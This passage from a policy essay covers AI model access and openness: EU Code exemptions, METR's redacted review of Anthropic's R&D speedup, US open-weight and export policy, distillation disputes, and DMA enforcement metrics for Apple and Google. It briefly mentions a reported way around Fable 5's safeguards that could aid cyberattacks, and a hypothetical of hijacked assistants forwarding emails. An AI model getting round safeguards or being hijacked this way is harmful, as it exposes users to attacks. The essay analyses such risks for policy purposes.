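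The Code drops the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already available for download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model unless it is better at something dangerous, such as designing a virus, which it may be even if it is worse overall. The exemption also means that one developer's duty can end because another company published a stronger model. Developers should compare dangerous capabilities one by one before they relax their security.

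A second concession lets signatories skip the independent evaluators they normally have to bring in if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. To show this, they need to compare benchmark results and features such as architecture. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki notes that a company usually has such information only about its own models or, potentially, open ones. An open model can therefore spare other developers some work. Being "similarly safe" can also excuse a developer from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the public may learn least about models that resemble earlier ones.

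### Publishing safety evidence with parts removed

A full account of how a developer trained and tested a model would help regulators and customers, but also competitors and attackers. Under the AI Act, these groups therefore get different amounts of detail. The AI Office can demand the technical documentation and must keep it confidential. Companies that build on the model get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, subject to protection for trade secrets. The public gets summaries. This protects secrets fairly well, but most readers have to rely on someone else's judgement.

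In 2026 the American company Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, though no such law required it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

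Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended heavily on it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

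Readers therefore know the conclusion and roughly where the gaps are. They can examine the benchmark trend, which gave 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, but they cannot weigh the rest of the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a competent reader might have reached a different conclusion from it. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and readers who find that too high cannot tell whether the redacted evidence would change their minds.

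Anthropic said the redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and also serves safety if faster competitors make AI more dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. They had similar difficulty checking Anthropic's claim that the gains behind its Mythos model came from human researchers rather than AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's admission that the most direct evidence for this claim was what it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

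Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

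A summary can leave the wrong impression even if each sentence in it is defensible. Developers could limit what readers lose by giving each redaction an expiry date, because a research method that would help a competitor now may be common knowledge in two years. They could also let a public authority read the full version, so that someone other than the company and an evaluator it invited has seen it.

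### American policy on open weights

In July 2025, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) made encouraging open-weight models an explicit goal of US policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for signs of Communist Party talking points. A January 2025 export rule had already put controls on some closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the department does not currently enforce the rule.

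US policy put more weight on security in June 2026, when the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

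Officials presented the resulting framework to companies in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and does not restrict open models after release. The government therefore reviews models that their developers could still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found disagreement about who benefits. Companies trying to catch up face fewer hurdles if their models are open, but customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

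Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach the capabilities of the leading closed ones. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system. A voluntary review can work like licensing if companies fear the consequences of skipping it.

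Officials worry most about Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use because they are cheap and good enough. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports a plan under discussion that would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb replied that it runs mostly American models and that approved US-based providers host the few Chinese ones it uses. A disclosure rule would not directly restrict these models, but officials hope it would discourage companies from using them. The rule would inform customers better if it also required companies to disclose who hosts the model, because a Chinese model on an American server does not by itself send data to China, though it can still write insecure code.

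As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically bans publishing model weights or requires a licence to do so. Such a law would raise a constitutional question because it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech, according to Vagle (2026) in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, has urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

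Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban on open-weight models would leave the world with Chinese models and no safer alternative. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He is right that a ban would not remove the Chinese models people have already downloaded. But his plan depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and according to AISI, no current approach guarantees safety. The government should therefore fund only models that remain acceptably safe after testers have tried to remove the safeguards.

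### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI's results support this security concern, as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and also found a real jump in exploiting flaws, but it was less certain of a practical gain in finding them.

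The main objection to such a programme is that it leaves some organisations out. A rural hospital benefits if its software supplier is on the list and issues a fix, but nobody on the list will check the booking portal that the hospital built itself. A security company with access also gains an advantage over one without it. The June executive order partly recognises the problem by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. But the August framework did not make clear who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

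Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

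Reddie traces the order to a report by an Amazon researcher, which described a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique also worked on models that had been on the market for months. On 26 June the department let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban on Fable 5 had ended by early August.

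Because the models were closed, Anthropic could withdraw them at once, and the government could order it to do so. The government did this in a letter that the Harvard Law Review describes as secret and issued without warning. Whether a model's reply to a foreign user is an export remains unsettled. If the technique did work on older models, the order removed a useful product from every customer and left much of the danger in place. The government also shut down a model whose users Anthropic could monitor, while published weights stayed outside the export rules. This gives developers that fear a similar letter a perverse incentive to publish their weights.

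### The dispute over distillation

Developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities by using its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is standard, but the accusation is about whose models the companies used and how they got access to them.

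Calling distillation "theft" overstates the legal protection that the American developers have. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, so a customer who does this may be in breach of contract. Copyright is a weaker argument because American law protects works by human authors. Trade secrecy is also difficult to claim for answers that the developer sells to any paying customer, though it may fit reasoning steps that the developer hides. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but that officials had taken no punitive action by late November. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that none of the companies had been placed on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The government was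 also inconsistent, since one federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Distillation raises a security concern because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and a copy cannot be recalled once it is published. It also lets competitors offer similar abilities at a lower price, so developers would have a commercial reason to oppose it even if it were safe. Restrictions on distillation therefore deserve the same scrutiny as any other security measure that also keeps out competitors.

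Anthropic introduced several technical measures in October. According to Zhou, one stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and another isolates newer models from older ones. The first measure also affects honest developers who edit a conversation to correct an agent's mistake or test its behavior. Limits on very large volumes of requests, with exceptions for customers who verify their identity, would affect fewer of these developers, but a determined company can get around the limits by spreading its requests over thousands of accounts.

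Hedlin suggests that the leading closed developers sell distillation rights to American developers of open models. This would replace some unauthorised copying with paid licensing. But the buyers would publish the resulting weights, and Chinese companies could download them. The seller would need to charge enough to cover this loss, and to exclude the most dangerous abilities from the training data by contract.

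### Choosing how much access to give

Between publishing a model and locking it away, developers have several options:

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | A copy to run, study and change | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one | Users can remove safeguards permanently |
| Paid access | Answers from the developer's servers | Monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards, withdraw the model | Competitors can distil it; customers depend on the developer's terms |
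| Vetted access | The same for chosen organisations, sometimes with fewer safeguards | All of this, and select the users | Organisations left out are less protected and may lose business |
| Inspection without release | A chance for evaluators to examine the model and internal evidence | Control any release and redact what evaluators publish | The public has to trust the evaluators; competitors gain nothing |

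A developer can open up a restricted model later but cannot reverse an open release, so a model with new dangerous abilities should start near the bottom of the table. Evaluators would examine it first, then vetted defenders would get access, and the public would get paid access once tests showed that the safeguards worked. Before publishing weights, the developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will run it that way. A model that adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download needs none of these stages, and delaying it would only hold back research and competition.

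Vetted access needs published criteria and an end date, or it can turn into a lasting privilege for large companies. Based on AISI's comparison, the end date could be when an open-weight model can do the same dangerous things as the closed one, because excluding a small security company then no longer keeps the ability away from attackers. After that, the developer should have to give another reason for the exclusion or admit the company on ordinary terms.

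## Checking that access and protection both work

Rules that appear to balance openness and security can still fail in practice. The two DMA decisions on Google will soon be tested, because Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 and open most of the Android features by August. The European Commission should decide what to measure before then. It will struggle to judge the results in 2028 without a record of how things stood beforehand.

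### Measures for each side

| Side | Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Uptake | People still using an outside service after three months | Low uptake may reflect a poor product |
| Access | Refusals | Requests refused, withdrawn or left unanswered, with reasons | A company that discourages requests has few to refuse |
| Access | Time to a decision | Days from the first request to an answer, and to working access | A company can restart the clock by asking for more information |
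| Access | Parity of performance | Speed, reliability and number of steps, compared with the platform's own service | A good average can conceal one crucial task that fails |
| Protection | Incidents | Confirmed cases per 100,000 users, and how each came to light | There may be few reports because nobody is looking |
| Protection | Re-identification tests | People whom independent testers identify in a realistic sample | Attackers' tools improve after the test |
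| Protection | Audit failures | Serious faults per audit, and the time taken to repair them | An easy audit finds few faults |

Request counts are a start, but they explain little. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), Apple received 102 interoperability requests between May and December 2025 and reported releasing solutions for 22. Alphabet had received 57 by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. Some of Apple's 22 solutions may answer earlier requests, so the figures don't give a success rate. Alphabet may have stalled, or Android may already have offered much of what developers wanted, and finding out which requires reading the requests.

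Epic Games, which runs a rival app store, reported that the share of iPhone users who gave up while installing its store fell from 65% to 25% after Apple changed the process in July 2025. Epic has long opposed Apple, but this is a more revealing measure because these users had already decided to try the store. It still can't show whether a warning screen stopped anyone from making a mistake.

Parity is harder to measure for AI. In its decision on iPhone features, the Commission set figures for delay and bandwidth on direct Wi-Fi connections. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission's April draft for Android described the technical parts of wake-word detection but set no comparable performance targets. If a rival's assistant then performs worse than Gemini, Google can blame the rival's model. A tester could check whether access is the cause by running the same assistant twice on one phone,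 once with Gemini's internal access and once with the access Google gives outsiders.

### When good access figures hide a failure

Suppose a phone maker lets certified outside assistants operate other apps. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 32 of 40 | 54 of 60 |
| Median time to a decision | 26 days | 9 days |
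| People using outside assistants | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Time to finish a standard task, compared with the phone maker's assistant | 40% longer | 10% longer |
| Reported hijackings | 20 | 60 |
| Certified assistants that failed a surprise retest | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Access has improved on every measure, but the evidence on protection is mixed. Reported hijackings fell from 4 to 2 per 100,000 users, while the share of assistants that failed the retest rose from 10% to 35%. Perhaps the certifiers answered faster because they had stopped trying new attacks. Reports of hijackings might not reflect this for a while, since a victim may never notice that an assistant forwarded an email, or may assume they sent it themselves.

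With only 20 retests a year, some of the rise could be chance, but the rise is still a good reason to retest the other certified assistants before approving more. A regulator that combined the six figures into one score might miss the problem, because the gains in access would outweigh it. It should set separate minimums for access and protection. The opposite failure is just as possible. Google's first search dataset protected users well but attracted almost no buyers.

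### Inspection and complaints

A regulator can look for failures itself or rely on outsiders to report them. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Relying on complaints is cheaper for the regulator and brings in people who know the product, but complaints reveal failures of access better than failures of protection. A developer knows when Apple refuses its request and has a reason to complain, while someone whose search record a stranger has recognised will probably never find out. The regulator therefore needs to inspect protection even when nobody has complained.

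Outsiders also need evidence to base a complaint on. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression group, asked the Commission to open proceedings on whether users can easily uninstall apps, citing Alphabet's compliance report and answers the company's representatives gave at a public workshop. But in the Commission's consultation on the DMA, several respondents called gatekeepers' compliance reports self-serving and asked for independent audits and published test results. Insiders can report anonymously through the Commission's whistleblower tool, which had received 152 submissions by the spring of 2026. In several cases, the information started or supported an investigation.

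The Commission's April draft for Android would have given outsiders much more information. It required an initial report, monthly reports, a report before the release of each feature, a final report on each feature and a report every six months. Google would have had to supply a public version of each report when it was due. Wolters Kluwer points out that the July text keeps this rule only for the final reports. Google must produce public versions of the others only if the Commission asks for them.

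Wolters Kluwer criticises the change because it leaves the Commission to monitor compliance largely alone. Developers may also learn about a bad design only once Google has finished it, when changing it is expensive.

There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, though. Monthly reports would describe unreleased Android features, which Apple could copy and attackers could study for weaknesses. Google's engineers may describe problems more frankly if competitors will not read about them. Developers who read the reports could also waste months building on a design that Google later drops. And the European Commission will still receive regular reports during the two years when it plans to watch Google most closely.

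These reasons justify withholding designs and unrepaired flaws, but they don't justify withholding whether a feature is late or which functions are missing. A short monthly public status report could give that information without helping an attacker. The Commission can still arrange this, since the July text lets it request public versions.

### Reopening a decision

Checks are of little use if nobody can change the arrangement when they reveal a problem. Article 8(9) of the DMA lets the Commission reopen a specification decision, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts have changed materially, if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the measures in the decision are not effective. Google could invoke the first ground if attackers found a new way to identify users, and a small search engine could invoke the third if the data proved useless.

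The search-data decision adds a review of the anonymisation method every two years. PPC Land (2026) expects the first in 2027, when competitors will have had the data for less than a year. That may be enough time to test whether outsiders can identify users, but probably not to see whether a search engine has improved.

An approved company can receive data for up to five years, so its contract has to allow for stricter anonymisation partway through. Stricter rules would not immediately fix the records the company already holds, which it may keep for 13 months. If the flaw in the anonymisation was serious, the Commission would need to order the early deletion of those records.

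The Commission is also not required to reopen the proceedings, and the original ones took almost six months. It could reduce the delay by announcing in advance which test result would lead it to seek a pause in sharing. That would also make it harder for Google to get a pause by citing a few alarming examples.

### What the DMA has changed so far

Neither Google decision has produced results yet, but the DMA's main duties have applied since March 2024. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) found the law "fit for purpose" and proposed no amendments. It reported that more than 40 companies had built services on the new tools for transferring data, and that new app stores and messaging services had entered the market.

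Privacy benefits directly because gatekeepers must now ask users before combining their personal data from separate services. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users withhold consent, and on some consent screens up to 90% refuse.

The Commission was reviewing a law that it alone enforces, and many of its figures came from companies with an interest in the outcome. It accepts that the DMA has not reached its full potential and is considering a more structured framework for assessing the law's impact. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is harsher. Its *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) blames "laissez-faire enforcement" and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance.

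The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives some support to both views. Apple improved its browser choice screen during an investigation, which the Commission then closed without a fine. But in April 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Apple made installing apps from outside its store too burdensome and confusing. That case was still open in March 2026, two years after the duty began to apply.

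The best evidence on switching concerns browsers. The DMA requires Apple and Google to show users a list of browsers to choose from. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in Firefox use in the EU and in countries without the rule. From 15 months after the rule began, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Akesson and colleagues link the larger effect on iPhones to the rollout, because Android showed the list mainly on new phones, while Apple also showed it on existing ones.

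This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for changes in Firefox's popularity that happened everywhere. But a large percentage increase from a small base can leave the market almost unchanged. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* attributes the findings to "independent researchers", yet two of the seven, Kush Amlani and Gemma Petrie, have worked for Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The result may still be right, but a team without such ties should repeat the study.

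Mozilla also counts more than six million selections of Firefox from choice screens. The number of users may be smaller, because one person may choose Firefox on two devices or stop using it a week later. Mozilla adds that people who choose Firefox this way are five times as likely to keep using it. Some of them may already have wanted Firefox, which probably explains part of the difference.

PPC Land describes a University of Antwerp analysis that found Google still had about 90% of the search market. It also found that the DMA had so far helped Firefox and Microsoft's Bing more than European challengers. The author expects the same with search data, because Bing and DuckDuckGo can use it immediately, while Ecosia and Qwant would first have to build the capacity. This would disappoint politicians who hope for European champions, but the DMA is meant to open markets, regardless of which countries'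 companies benefit.

### The missing figures on malware and fraud

Apple has long warned that app stores other than its own would expose iPhone users to malware and fraud. EU users have been able to install apps from such stores since March 2024, but no one appears to have published a measurement of whether malware or fraud on iPhones rose as a result. The European Commission discusses the new stores in its staff paper but gives no figures for malware or fraud, and it describes public data on how many people use the stores as "difficult to obtain".

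The lack of a known wave of attacks is only mildly reassuring. If few people use the new stores, criminals have little reason to target them. Apple still screens apps from other stores for known malware, so even a low number of attacks would not show that unscreened apps are safe. Comparing Android before and after the DMA doesn't help either, because Android already allowed outside app stores and Google reported no changes to its policies.

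A useful study would copy the method of the browser research, comparing infections and fraud losses per million iPhones inside and outside the EU, before and after March 2024. It would also separate the results by the source of the app involved. Apple knows which apps it has blocked, and banks know which customers have lost money, but neither can easily connect the two. The Commission could request Apple's data and ask national regulators to help obtain the banks' data. Until someone does this, there is little evidence for either Apple's warnings or its critics' reassurances.

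### Features withheld in the EU

Users also bear a cost if a company launches a product everywhere except in the EU. In its review, the Commission discusses changed interfaces and extra choices as costs to users, but not features that never arrived. Apple has withheld or delayed at least these:

| Feature | Apple confirmed the delay | What happened next | What would help show the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
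| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools | June 2024 | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 | What Apple changed for competitors before the launch |
| iPhone Mirroring, which lets a Mac control an iPhone | June 2024 | Still missing in September 2025 | Whether a version for other computers would expose more data |
| New screen-sharing tools in SharePlay | June 2024 | Apple ruled out a launch that year | Apple's records of which duty it thought applied |
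| Live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | Reached the EU in December 2025 | Whether engineers spent the delay building access for other headphones |
| Visited places and preferred routes in Apple Maps | September 2025 | Apple gave no date | Whether competitors could have claimed the same location data |
| Siri AI on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches | June 2026 | Apple gave no date | Apple's proposals to the Commission and tests of their safety |

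Apple's explanation has hardly changed. In 2024 it said the DMA's interoperability duties could force it to compromise its products in ways that "risk user privacy and data security", as DW reported. Then competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager called Apple's decision a "stunning" declaration that it was disabling competition, according to PocketGamer.biz's *EU*. In September 2025 Apple asked for the DMA to be repealed. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters there was "absolutely no intention" of repealing it, Fortune (2025) reported.

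The accounts of the Siri AI talks differ more sharply. Apple said it had offered an EU version that limited the data virtual assistants could access, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Apple proposed an 18-month transition in which other assistants would connect through an intermediary system. Regnier described this as a request for an exemption from the DMA for at least 18 months, according to razomua.media's *Apple asked to be exempted from DMA for 18 months* (2026). The Commission refused, and Regnier said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only".

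The Commission had little legal room for a waiver, because a new version of Siri fits none of the DMA's grounds for exemption or suspension. But a timetable is different from a waiver, and a month later the Commission gave Google just over a year to open most of the Android features, with Gemini staying on sale in the meantime. If Apple was offering to build access in stages, it could fairly ask for similar treatment, but if it wanted 18 months without serious competition for Siri, the Commission was right to refuse. Publishing Apple's proposal, with any security details removed, would show which description is closer.

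Comparing products can help identify the cause of a delay. Apple Intelligence reached Macs in the EU in October 2024, about five months before it reached iPhones there. The DMA covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so it probably explains the gap better than translation work or the GDPR does. The comparison doesn't show whether Apple needed the time to comply safely, wanted to avoid sharing the feature, or hoped that frustrated customers would turn against the law. Internal engineering plans from before the announcement would be better evidence than either side's press statements.

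Apple could also have asked the Commission to specify what Siri AI was required to offer competitors. The DMA lets gatekeepers request such a decision, though the Commission may decline. By April 2026 no gatekeeper had made a request, even though gatekeepers had complained that the rules were unclear. A request would have shown that Apple wanted an answer it could act on, though not that its security concerns were sound.

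Reviewers should record each withheld feature separately, with the length of the delay, the number of people affected and the disputed cause. The headline figure of 450 million people without Siri AI is roughly the EU's whole population, including the 60% or so of mobile users who have Android phones. Reviewers should not blame the DMA for every delay, because a gatekeeper could then make the law look worse by withholding more features. They should still count the delays, which are a real loss to people who bought the same phone as everyone else.
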